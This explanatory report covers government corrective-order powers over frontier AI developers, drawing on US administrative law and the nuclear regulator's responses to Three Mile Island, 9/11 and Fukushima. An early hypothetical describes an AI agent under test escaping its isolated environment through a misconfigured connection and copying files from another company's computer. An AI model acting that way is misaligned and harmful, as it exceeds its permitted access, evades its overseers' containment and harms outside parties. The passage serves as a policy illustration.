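# Government power to order AI developers to change their safety and security procedures after incidents

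## The power in question and the terms needed

Regulators of several dangerous industries can order an operator to change how it works after an accident. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has this power over nuclear plants, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over aircraft makers, the Transportation Security Administration over the security of airlines and pipelines, and the Federal Select Agent Program over laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also have accidents, and the question is whether a government may tell a developer which procedures to change after a serious one. This question arises mainly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

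A corrective order is a binding government instruction to a named operator, or to all operators of a kind, to change specified procedures or equipment. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed such a power for AI, called "security-strengthening authority". The usual trigger is an incident, meaning an event that operators must report to the regulator, which in many industries includes near misses. Ortega gives the example of a nuclear utility that notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment, a barrier against the escape of radiation, had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core was about to melt.

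### One incident, six responses

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, inside a closed test environment. The test machines need to download software, so an engineer has opened a network connection but misconfigured it to allow traffic to any address on the internet. The agent gets stuck on a task, finds the connection, reaches another company's computer and copies some files that help. Staff notice two days later and shut the agent down. It has injured nobody.

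A halt order is a binding instruction to stop or restrict an activity. The government could use one to make the developer stop testing agents. The developer would then have a strong reason to look for the fault, because it would want to resume testing, but it would still choose the repair itself. If the order expired after thirty days, the connection could still be open.

A fine would penalize the developer and might frighten others into checking their networks, but it would not oblige them to. In the United States, fines also raise a constitutional problem, because the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in traditional civil suits. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court barred the securities regulator from imposing penalties for fraud in in-house proceedings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court upheld the telecommunications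 regulator's penalties by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026, because a company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the government has won before a jury. The Court had stressed in *Jarkesy* that penalties punish, whereas an order to change a procedure is closer to an injunction, which judges have historically granted without juries. A corrective order therefore probably avoids the problem, though a penalty for defying it may not.

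A general rule would apply to every frontier developer, including those that have not yet had an accident. It could, for example, require them to test the isolation of their systems before each run of an agent. But it would come late, and its wording would have to suit companies with different systems.

An investigator's recommendation would give the developer the best account of what went wrong. Investigators use root cause analysis to trace the escape past the bad setting to whatever let the setting go unnoticed, perhaps that no second person checked network changes. But the developer could ignore the recommendation. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and a separate agency, the FAA, makes the binding rules.

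Refusing a licence works only where the developer needs permission. The agency could then withhold approval of the next model until it was satisfied with the developer's network. This is a serious threat, but it takes effect only when the developer applies, which may be long after the incident. The agency can also use licensing to require a correction before then. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 law on how federal agencies act, defines "licensing" to include modifying a licence or attaching conditions to it, so an agency can write a new procedure into an existing operator's licence.

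A corrective order would require the developer to fix the fault itself. It might give the developer ten days to block every outgoing connection from the test machines except to a short list of addresses, have a second engineer approve each change to the list, and send the agency the logs. The agency might instead set a performance-based requirement, which specifies only the result and leaves the method to the developer. Here, the required result would be that no agent under test can reach a machine outside the test network. The agency could also send the same instruction to other developers with the same setup.

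Officials need only believe that an activity is dangerous to order a halt, but to order a correction they must understand the fault well enough to name a repair. If they name the wrong repair, the developer must still carry it out. The distinction between halt orders and corrective orders is not sharp. For example, "No agent tests until you close that connection" is formally a halt order, but it effectively requires a specific repair.

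### Where an agency gets its powers

An American agency can issue a corrective order only if Congress has given it the authority to do so, even if the order would be sensible. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* quotes the Supreme Court's description of agencies as "creatures of statute". Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act (as printed by the National Archives) sets the same limit on substantive rules, orders and sanctions.

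Judges read such grants closely, as the Supreme Court did on 20 February 2026 when it ruled against tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers statute. The statute lets the president "regulate" or "prohibit" imports. Government lawyers argued that a power to ban imports includes the milder power to tax them. The Court answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026).

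The parallel with AI is loose, because telling a company to change a procedure, unlike taxing it, is regulation in the ordinary sense of the word. Still, an agency that had only the power to halt a model could not safely assume it could also dictate the developer's network settings. Three of the six justices in the majority also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires "clear congressional authorization" for agency action of extraordinary economic or political significance. The other three thought that ordinary reading of the statute was enough. An agency that claims to find a power over frontier AI in an old, general statute should expect the doctrine to be raised in court.

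### Orders, rules and good cause

In US administrative law, an order decides a particular matter, such as what one company must do about one fault. A rule sets requirements for the future, usually for a whole class of people. The distinction matters because agencies normally have to put rules through notice and comment but can issue orders without it.

The distinction between an order and a rule is also imprecise. The statutory definition of a rule includes statements of "particular applicability", and *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021) describes a case in which the Environmental Protection Agency wrote a regulation that would apply to a single company. An appeals court held that the company was not entitled to a trial-type hearing, because many other people had an interest in the result. "Corrective order" therefore describes what a measure does, and its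 legal form may be an order, a rule or an amended licence. An agency that requires the same change across a whole industry will often have to treat it as a rule.

In notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority for the rule. Anyone may send written comments, which the agency must consider. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and waits at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. This is too slow for an urgent fix, such as closing an open connection.

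An agency may skip the comments and the thirty-day wait if it finds "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The exception covers emergencies, and accidents have been a standard example from the beginning. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) quotes the attorney general's 1947 manual on the Act, which gives the hypothetical example of the aviation regulator of the day learning from an accident investigation that it had to change a safety rule without delay.

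Courts read the good cause exception narrowly and require factual support. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) describes two contrasting decisions by the same appeals court. In 1989 the court rejected emergency rules that the FAA had taken two years to issue. In 1995 it let the FAA impose helicopter safety rules without public comment after seven fatal accidents in nine months. An agency that wanted to bind all frontier developers a week after the hypothetical escape could show that it had acted quickly, but it could cite only one incident and no casualties. Courts have refused to accept "speculation" without support in the agency's record, so much would depend on whether officials could show that other developers had the same weakness.

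Agencies still use the exception often. Government Accountability Office figures for 2003 to 2010, reported by the Congressional Research Service, imply that roughly a quarter of federal rules skipped prior comment at least partly for good cause. Many agencies then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. The agency should later replace it with a considered version, but the American Action Forum, a think tank, found no replacement for 69% of interim final rules under President Obama and 82% in President Trump's first term. Hart-Curran and Kranz object that the second Trump administration has also regularly used the exception to weaken or repeal rules before courts can review them.

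### Hearings and court review

When the agency proceeds by order against one company, the company will want a hearing. If Congress has required a hearing "on the record", the agency must hold something close to a trial, with evidence, cross-examination and an administrative law judge, who is unusually independent of the agency. Harrington and Sheffner point out that the vast majority of agency decisions do not follow this model. Instead, the particular statute or the agency's own regulations set the procedure, and the Constitution's Due Process Clause requires a flexible minimum where a decision affects life, liberty or property. Before suspending or withdrawing a licence, an agency must normally give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. It need not do so if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise, and after a serious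 accident the agency can usually argue that this second exception applies.

Once the agency's decision is final, the company can normally challenge it in court. Judges will set the decision aside if it exceeds the statute or is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means unreasonable or badly explained. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means but still defer to agencies on facts and policy. In the invented case, they would give weight to the agency's engineers on how the agent got out, but not to its lawyers' opinion that Congress had allowed the order. These rules come from the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)*.

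Court review can also come too late to help. The first of the tariffs dated from February 2025, and they stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled a year later, because the lower courts had paused their rulings against them. A developer that rebuilt its test systems during a similar wait would gain little from winning its case.

Congress also cannot now easily make such a power independent of the White House. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Court's reasoning covers officials who carry out the law generally, though it left open the question of the Federal Reserve.

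### What a safety framework contains

Some of the procedures that an order might change are in the safety framework that an AI developer writes for itself. This document sets out how the developer assesses severe risks, secures its models and decides on their use. Some laws use the terms "frontier AI framework" or "safety and security protocol" instead.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares a total of nine state bills, international codes and industry schemes, and finds four duties in all of them. The developer must write and apply a framework, assess the model's dangerous capabilities, take measures against them, and publish the framework, with commercial secrets redacted if necessary. Nearly all the schemes also require developers to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine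 its output, from theft. Many require incident reports, which are due within 72 hours under New York's law.

The American bills cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. They apply the word "catastrophic" only to harm on the scale of 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars. A framework written for risks of that size may well commit a developer to isolated testing without mentioning outgoing connections. After the hypothetical escape, an agency might want the developer to keep a promise already in its framework, which is ordinary enforcement. It might instead want a stricter promise, or a change in daily engineering practice that the framework never mentioned. That last change would require a much broader power.

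### Seven questions

Powers to correct an operator's procedures vary a good deal between industries. They can be compared using seven questions, which apply to reactor operators and pathogen laboratories as well as to AI developers.

1. **What triggers the power?** It may take a disaster or a near miss, or new information may be enough without any incident.
2. **What must the agency find?** Some statutes call for an unsafe condition, others for a breach of existing requirements, and the agency may or may not have to weigh the cost of the change.
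3. **Whom does the order bind?** It could be the developer whose agent escaped, or every developer with similar test systems.
4. **How exact is the change?** "Keep agents inside the test network" leaves the engineers free. A list of permitted addresses does not, and it goes out of date sooner.
5. **How fast does it take effect?** An agency that must act within hours will know less about the cause than one that can wait for the investigators.
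6. **How can the operator challenge it?** Much depends on whether the operator must obey while it argues.
7. **How does it end?** The order may lapse on a fixed date, on proof of the repair, or when a permanent rule replaces it. With no such provision, the operator may still be following it long after replacing the equipment that failed.

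## Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought it was shut because a light on their panel had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received a signal to close.

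Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators cut them back because their instruments showed a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the cooling system. They had been trained to avoid overfilling it. With the valve open, that reading did not show how much water covered the core. About half the core melted, though the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

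The same accident had nearly happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions on when they could safely reduce emergency cooling. The company had still not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later. Revised instructions might have saved the reactor, but no regulator had ordered the company to issue them.

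### The orders of May 1979

The Atomic Energy Act allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to issue such "regulations or orders as it may deem necessary" to govern the design and operation of plants, as the D.C. Circuit quotes it in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The NRC did not have to show that anyone had broken a rule, and it can use this power even when there has been no incident.

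Between 7 and 17 May 1979, the NRC ordered every plant similar in design to Three Mile Island to shut down, or stay shut, until its owner had completed a list of urgent changes. The changes were meant to help the reactors cope if they lost their normal water supply, as Three Mile Island had. The first order came 40 days after the accident. The Rancho Seco plant in California was already shut on 7 May, so its order kept it shut (NRC, 1979).

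According to NRC (1979) minutes, the commissioners voted 5–0 to approve the orders for Rancho Seco and for three reactors at Oconee in South Carolina. Each order took effect immediately and would last until the owner had satisfactorily completed the work. The minutes also show that the agency could move so fast because its staff had already agreed the changes with the owners. The orders confirmed those agreements, so the owners were unlikely to demand hearings.

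Some critics thought the agency had settled for too little. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had urged the commissioners in April to close all the Babcock & Wilcox plants until somebody understood the accident. It now petitioned them to shut two Oconee reactors immediately, arguing that the order's short-term remedies brought only limited improvement. On the other side, the president of Mississippi Power and Light sent a telegram about the loss of nine plants before the summer peak in demand.

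### From letters to binding commitments

The NRC moved more slowly with the rest of the industry and began with requests. Later in 1979 it wrote to every operating plant about the short-term lessons its staff had drawn, asking each owner to commit within 30 days to a list of changes and a schedule. One change was to install a remotely operated vent at the highest point of the cooling system to release trapped gas.

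The staff then gathered all their proposals into an action plan, NUREG-0660. The commissioners approved only some of it for use at plants, and the NRC issued those items in November 1980 as NUREG-0737. NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), the title of that document, is a long letter from the agency's director of licensing. It sets out which plants each item applied to, when the work was due and how the staff would review it. In September the staff had held four regional meetings to explain the items and hear from the industry, and the NRC then revised them.

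A letter is not an order, however, even when the NRC calls its contents "requirements". The agency makes owners answer letters mainly through a regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(f), which according to NRC guidelines covers requests both to single plants and to the whole industry. The owner must reply in writing and under oath, so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The regulation requires only an answer, but an owner asked when it will install a vent can hardly refuse to install one, because the agency can change its licence.

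The NRC finally turned the replies into orders. That July, the NRC (1981) sent the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin an order based on five letters from the owner, the latest only days old. The order legally bound the owner to its promises, but it could have done little to speed up the work, because it covered items that the staff had wanted finished before 30 June. The agency was still turning promises into legal duties four years after the accident. The orders that the NRC (1983) issued to Carolina Power & Light in March covered items due from July 1981 onwards.

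This method let owners, who knew their own plants, propose workable schedules, and it spared the agency from fighting dozens of hearings. It also let owners bargain over dates. In the early years, the agency relied on the threat of an order to get changes made at most plants, and it issued the orders late.

### What changed in the control room

The most important procedural change was to the emergency instructions. Before 1979, operators generally had to decide what kind of accident they were facing and then follow the instructions for it. The crew at Three Mile Island misdiagnosed the accident, so good instructions for a leak would not have helped them. The new, symptom-based instructions start from instrument readings. If the cooling water is close to boiling, for example, operators keep the emergency pumps running, whatever the cause. The NRC's 1983 supplement, *Clarification of TMI action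 plan requirements. Requirements for emergency response capability*, covered the new instructions together with reviews of control-room design and a display that would put the main safety readings in one place.

The agency also made plants put a technical adviser with engineering training on each shift, and it raised the standards for training and licensing operators. The NRC's list of procedural items includes a system for checking that staff have done a task correctly. Three Mile Island had needed one because somebody had left valves closed on the backup water supply, and the crew took eight minutes to find them. Another item had the reactor's manufacturer review a plant's procedures. This is directly relevant to Three Mile Island, where the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had never sent its warning outside the company.

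Some of these instructions were exact, and others set only a result. An inspector could check that a plant had installed a vent by looking at it. The instruction "Verify that staff perform tasks correctly" left nearly everything to the plant, and an inspector had to watch people at work to know whether the plant was complying.

### The slower route after Browns Ferry

The NRC responded to a serious accident four years before Three Mile Island mainly through guidance and then a general rule. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to a temporary polyurethane seal around some cables. According to an NRC history, the fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors affected. The backup systems were of limited use because their cables ran close to those of the systems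 they backed up.

The NRC drew up fire guidelines in 1976 and negotiated with each plant over how to meet them. Many points remained in dispute until November 1980, more than five and a half years after the fire, when the NRC settled them with a rule for older plants. One option under the rule was to separate duplicate sets of cables by 20 feet, with nothing combustible in between, and add fire detectors and automatic suppression.

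The choice between orders and rules explains only part of the difference. In May 1979 the NRC was dealing with a few plants of one design and asking for changes that would take weeks, whereas cable routes differ from plant to plant and are expensive to move. Three Mile Island also drew far more public attention. Even so, the older plants ran for years without a settled fire standard while the agency and the owners argued, and the owners had little reason to hurry.

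### Resident inspectors

The NRC's resident inspectors, who work full-time at a plant, predate the Three Mile Island accident, though accounts sometimes credit the accident with creating the programme. *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes a two-year trial that began in June 1974 with two inspectors covering four reactor sites. Until then, inspectors had travelled from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at plants. The commissioners approved the idea in 1977, and the NRC dates the programme's launch to 1978.

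The accident at first delayed the resident inspector programme. The NRC had wanted 49 inspectors living near their sites by the end of September 1979 but had 40, partly because it had moved staff to deal with Three Mile Island. It then set a target of 157 for the following year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the accident sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors. This helped because the NRC was then issuing many requirements about how people do their jobs, which inspectors who visited only occasionally would have struggled to check.

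### The backfit rule

The many new requirements led to a dispute over backfits, which are changes that the NRC imposes on plants it has already licensed. The current regulation, *Backfitting* (eCFR), extends the term to the procedures and organization needed to run a plant, so both a new valve and a new staffing rule can count as backfits.

The NRC had had a backfit rule since 1970. It allowed the agency to require a change that would bring substantial additional protection, but by the end of the 1970s it had few supporters. As the D.C. Circuit recounts, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985 the head of the agency's reform task force made nearly the opposite complaint, saying that the staff's backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some cases might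 have made plants less safe. GAO found that people could not agree on what a backfit was. It wanted a tighter definition and a designated NRC official to approve each backfit on the basis of a documented analysis.

The NRC's 1985 rule added a cost test. To impose a backfit, the agency must now find that it would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at the plant. The agency weighs nine factors, including the change in risk to the public, the radiation dose to workers, the cost of downtime, and whether the backfit would make the plant more complicated to run, which is one way a safety measure can do harm.

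The rule made exceptions for changes needed to make a plant comply with existing requirements and for those needed to avoid "undue risk", the NRC's other term for a lack of adequate protection. But the agency said in its explanation of the rule that the second exception did not cover new or modified views of what counted as undue risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and the NRC lost the case because of this passage.

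An accident might convince the NRC that no reactor is adequately safe without a gas vent, which it had never before thought essential. Under the 1985 wording, the vent would still have had to pass the cost test. The dispute was therefore about what the NRC could do when an accident changed its view of the minimum needed for adequate safety.

The D.C. Circuit read the Atomic Energy Act as setting two levels of protection. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and it may not consider cost when defining or enforcing that minimum. It may also require improvements beyond the minimum, weighing their costs as strictly as it likes. The judges acknowledged that the word "adequate" leaves the agency some discretion, but the section does not mention cost, and they also relied on an old Supreme Court decision and the NRC's earlier reading of the law. They rejected the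 group's broader argument that the agency could never consider cost in a backfit. They struck down the 1985 rule because it allowed the NRC to consider cost when defining the minimum.

The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with a new exception for "defining or redefining" the adequate level of protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged this version too. Judge Abner Mikva again wrote for the court in the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. This time the court sided with the NRC, holding the revised rule valid on its face in July 1989, according to *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), a digest in the Environmental Law Reporter.

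In the current text, the NRC can skip the cost test in three cases:

| Ground for the change | What the NRC must show | Does cost matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The plant falls short of its licence, a rule, an order or its own written commitments | Only in choosing between adequate methods |
| Adequate protection | The plant needs the change to reach the existing minimum | Only in choosing between adequate methods |
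| A new minimum | The NRC is defining or redefining adequate protection | Not in setting the minimum |
| Any other improvement | A substantial increase in protection that justifies the cost | Yes |

The agency must document its reasons for using an exception, but if a danger is urgent, it may act first and document them afterwards. If several methods would be adequate, the owner can ordinarily choose between them.

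The legal basis the NRC chooses for an order matters a good deal. It relied on adequate protection again for orders after 11 September 2001 and after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when it wanted changes at many plants at once. On the basis of compliance, the agency can enforce a plant owner's written promise without any cost analysis, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise owners to promise less.

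### A backfit calculation

An invented example shows how the cost test works. The NRC wants an older plant to install an extra cooling pump at a total cost of $4 million, including lost production. Engineers estimate that the pump would cut the chance of a severe accident from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000, and the plant has 30 years left to run. Over its remaining life, the pump would reduce the chance of an accident by

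(0.0001 − 0.00005) × 30 = 0.0015.

Suppose an accident would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem, a unit that adds up everyone's radiation dose. The pump would avert an expected 0.0015 × 2,000,000 = 3,000 person-rem. In the 1980s the NRC conventionally valued each person-rem averted at $1,000, so the benefit comes to $3 million. Even if halving the risk is a "substantial" increase in protection, the pump fails the test because it costs more than that.

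But an accident would also destroy the plant. If that loss came to $2 billion, the pump would save another 0.0015 × $2 billion = $3 million on average, which raises the benefit to $6 million, and the pump passes. The Union of Concerned Scientists had attacked the 1985 rule because the prescribed analysis left out the money that a backfit saves by preventing an accident. It also objected to heavy reliance on probabilistic risk assessment, the method that produces figures such as 1 in 10,000. If the true risk is ten times higher, and the pump still halves it, the benefit rises to $60 million. (These sums ignore discounting, which would lower the benefit.) The calculation doesn't matter if the NRC finds that the plant needs the pump for adequate protection.

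Under the backfit procedures that the NRC adopted in 1986, a plant owner could appeal at each stage of the staff's decision, but the public could not comment at any stage.

Pressure to limit required changes has continued. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing to carry out an executive order from President Trump. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal would raise the threshold for requiring design changes during construction, partly by no longer accepting greater standardization as a reason. It would also let owners make more low-risk changes without prior approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commissioners would have a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

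### Did the changes work, and at what price?

No American commercial reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The country's reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) before the accident, and have run for well over 4,000 since. This is some evidence that reactors became safer, but not strong evidence, because even if the risk had never changed, a single accident would have had about a one in ten chance of falling in the first tenth of those reactor-years. Reactors also spend much less time out of service than they did in the 1980s, though owners had strong commercial reasons to reduce outages.

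The engineering case for particular changes is stronger than the statistical evidence. Operators at two plants had made the same mistake in response to the same type of valve failure, and symptom-based instructions address that mistake directly. That argument does not apply to every item in the action plan, and the agency's critics in the 1980s were probably right that it had imposed some items with little thought for their cost or side effects.

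The total cost of the changes made after Three Mile Island is hard to establish. Companies building plants in 1979 had to redesign them during construction, and many of these plants cost far more than earlier ones. But construction costs had been rising for years before the accident, and high interest rates and slow growth in electricity demand also hurt half-built plants. The task force's figure of "billions" covers the staff's backfits in general, not just the changes made after Three Mile Island.

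The industry's own efforts make the NRC's contribution harder to isolate. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. In 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the Department of Energy describes as a way to unify the industry's approach to management, training and operation. INPO sends teams to inspect plants and reports the results confidentially to their owners.

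INPO cannot issue orders, but unlike the NRC, it can press an owner to do better than the legal minimum without preparing a backfit analysis or defending one in court. Owners also have a self-interested reason to listen, because an accident at one company's plant can shut down other companies' plants, as happened to the other Babcock & Wilcox owners in May 1979. INPO's confidentiality makes it easier for plants to be frank with it, but also prevents outsiders from knowing how often owners ignore its advice.

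## Nuclear plants after 11 September 2001 and Fukushima

Twice since 2000, the NRC has changed the licence of every operating American reactor in response to a disaster elsewhere. It did so in 2002 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2012 after the meltdowns at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. Both times it issued the orders first and settled much of the detail afterwards, whereas after Three Mile Island it had mostly collected promises from owners and made them binding later.

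### How the NRC changes a licence by order

The regulation that governs these orders, eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, lets the NRC modify, suspend or revoke a licence by serving an order on the owner. The NRC must allege either a violation or "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that it considers sufficient to justify the order. The second ground lets it issue an order to an owner that has broken no rule, because of something it learned from another plant or another country.

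The owner normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and may demand a hearing. Anyone else the order might harm can also ask for one. The NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was wilful.

An owner can separately challenge the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) clarified that the owner must first produce some evidence for this, and that the NRC's staff must then persuade the hearing officer that "adequate evidence" supports the order and its urgency. The staff have five days to reply. The owner must obey the order during the challenge because the officer cannot suspend it, and even if the owner wins, the order stays in force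 until the commissioners decide otherwise.

An owner that consents in writing to an order gives up its right to a hearing and to any later court challenge. Consent also frees the NRC from the backfit rule. The NRC therefore has good reason to negotiate before it issues an order, as it did in May 1979.

### The security order of February 2002

On 25 February 2002 the NRC ordered stronger security at all 104 commercial reactors. It had sent plant operators a series of advisories after the attacks, and its *Order Modifying Licenses* (EA-02-026) acknowledged that they had responded adequately. The NRC issued the order because the threat had lasted longer than it expected and it wanted the measures to be consistent and legally binding. According to an NRC press release (2002), some of the requirements formalized steps that operators had already taken.

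The seven-page public text does not describe any of the security measures, which are in an attachment that the NRC withheld as safeguards information, a protected category of security information. The public text does give the timetable. Owners had 20 days to submit a schedule and until 31 August 2002 to finish. Within the same 20 days, an owner could tell the NRC that a measure was impossible, unnecessary at its site or in conflict with another rule. If a measure would make the plant less safe to run, as a new locked door might by slowing operators on their way to a valve, the owner had to report this and could propose another way to achieve the same aim. The order had no expiry date and would last until the NRC announced a significant change in the threat or decided on other changes after a full review of its security rules.

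Section B.5.b of the attachment later became the best-known part of the order. It required plants to prepare for losing large areas of the site to fire or explosion from any cause, including the crash of a large aircraft. Plants had to be able to use readily available resources to cool the reactor core and the spent fuel pool and to keep the containment working.

An engineer could not tell from that wording how many pumps to buy, how much water they must move or how soon. An owner might have thought a fire engine and some hose were enough, and an inspector would have struggled to prove otherwise. The NRC supplied the detail over several years. In February 2005, three years after the order, its staff issued secret guidance on best practices, and inspectors then visited the plants. In 2006 the industry proposed a way to complete the remaining work, and the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote guidelines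 on the strategies plants needed. The NRC endorsed the guidelines that December in a letter it also withheld from the public. Inspectors checked the results at each site from 2008, and in 2009 the agency made the duty a general rule, 10 CFR 50.54(hh)(2).

The loose wording let the NRC act in early 2002, before it had finished its own review and while it knew little about what each site could manage. But plants were under a legal duty for at least three years before anyone settled what would satisfy it. Keeping the details secret from attackers also prevented independent engineers from judging whether the strategies would work.

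### What inspectors found in 2011

The Fukushima accident prompted the NRC to re-examine the B.5.b equipment. On 23 March 2011, twelve days after the tsunami, it issued instructions for a special inspection, according to its reply to a congressman's questions. The aim was a "high-level look" at preparedness (NRC, 2011). The NRC announced that nine sites had problems with details of their B.5.b strategies and three had problems with their plans for a total loss of power, but that none of them undermined a plant's ability to respond. The problems it cited included equipment that would not start.

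NRC's *Summary of Observations* raised more concern about the pattern, reporting a potential industry trend of failing to maintain equipment and strategies for severe events. The news organization ProPublica read the inspection reports and found deficiencies at 60 of 65 sites, including missing equipment, poor training and blocked drains, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nuke Plant Inspections Find Flaws in Disaster Readiness*. ProPublica's number was much higher, probably because it included small faults, and ProPublica agreed that most were easy to fix.

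Inspectors had checked these plants only a few years earlier. Owners had bought the equipment but had little daily reason to maintain pumps they hoped never to use. In May 2011, according to the National Academies, the NRC sent all owners a bulletin requiring them to verify that they still complied. NRC staff finished reviewing the answers in July 2012.

### The orders of March 2012

At Fukushima, the first large wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake and left five of the six reactors without alternating-current power. Operators eventually could no longer cool the three reactors that had been running, and the fuel in all three was badly damaged. The American B.5.b strategies would have been poorly suited to this accident because their designers had assumed damage to part of a single reactor.

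An NRC task force made twelve recommendations in July 2011. It found that American plants posed no imminent risk but should be better prepared for events more severe than their designs allowed for. In December, members of Congress negotiating the NRC's budget told it to carry out the recommendations at least as fast as its staff had planned. By then the staff had begun a series of more than a dozen public meetings and aimed to have orders out before the first anniversary of the accident. The NRC issued three orders on 12 March 2012, a day after the anniversary, and replaced one of them in 2013.

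| Order | Reactors | Required change | Ground under the backfit rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA-12-049 | All | Cool the fuel and protect containment at every reactor on a site at once, without normal power | Adequate protection | Two refuelling cycles after submitting a plan, or end of 2016 if sooner |
| EA-12-050 | 31 boiling-water reactors | Install reliable containment vents | Adequate protection | The same |
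| EA-12-051 | All | Install gauges that show the water level in fuel pools from a distance | None: the NRC exempted the order | The same |
| EA-13-109 (2013) | The same 31 | Make the vents work even after the core has melted | Adequate protection for the basic vent, cost test for the rest | June 2018 and June 2019 at the latest |

NRC's *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses with Regard to Requirements for Mitigation* (2012) imposed the largest task. A plant must first cope using the equipment already installed, then using portable equipment kept on site, and finally using supplies from elsewhere that can keep the fuel cool indefinitely. The requirement is performance-based and doesn't specify which pumps to buy. NRC staff had originally planned a more prescriptive order. In December 2011 the industry proposed FLEX, a scheme based on portable pumps and generators, and the discussions that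 followed led the staff to make the order less prescriptive. The industry later opened two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send spare equipment to any plant.

In August 2012, NRC staff published *Compliance with Order EA-12-049*, which described an acceptable way to comply. Owners had to submit plans by 28 February 2013 and report progress every six months. The NRC had again issued an order before anybody had worked out how to comply with it, but this time the guidance took less than six months and was public.

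The orders took effect immediately, although the NRC had found no imminent danger, and gave owners almost five years to finish the work. Immediate effect made the planning duty binding from the first day and prevented owners from postponing it by demanding a hearing. By August 2019, the work on power and fuel pools was largely complete, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). The industry estimates that it has spent about $4 billion in total on changes after Fukushima, including work that the orders did not cover.

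### The argument over legal grounds

NRC staff wanted to base all three orders on the backfit rule's exception for redefining adequate protection. Borchardt (2012), the agency's most senior staff official, proposed this to the commissioners in *Proposed Orders and Requests for Information in Response to Lessons Learned*. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, approved the orders on the basis of adequate protection.

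In *Commissioner Ostendorff's Comments on SECY-12-0025*, Ostendorff (2012) agreed that the plants needed the changes but objected to the reasoning that the NRC was "raising the bar". Ostendorff argued that the NRC had learned from an unexpected event that its existing rules were not enough to reach the old minimum, and that it had traditionally used orders in such cases, including after 11 September. Ostendorff thought a new minimum should come through a rule, with public comment. The NRC adopted this position for the power and vent orders. Plants had to do the same work under either reasoning, because cost was irrelevant in both cases, but formally redefining the minimum might have committed the agency to stricter rules on other severe events.

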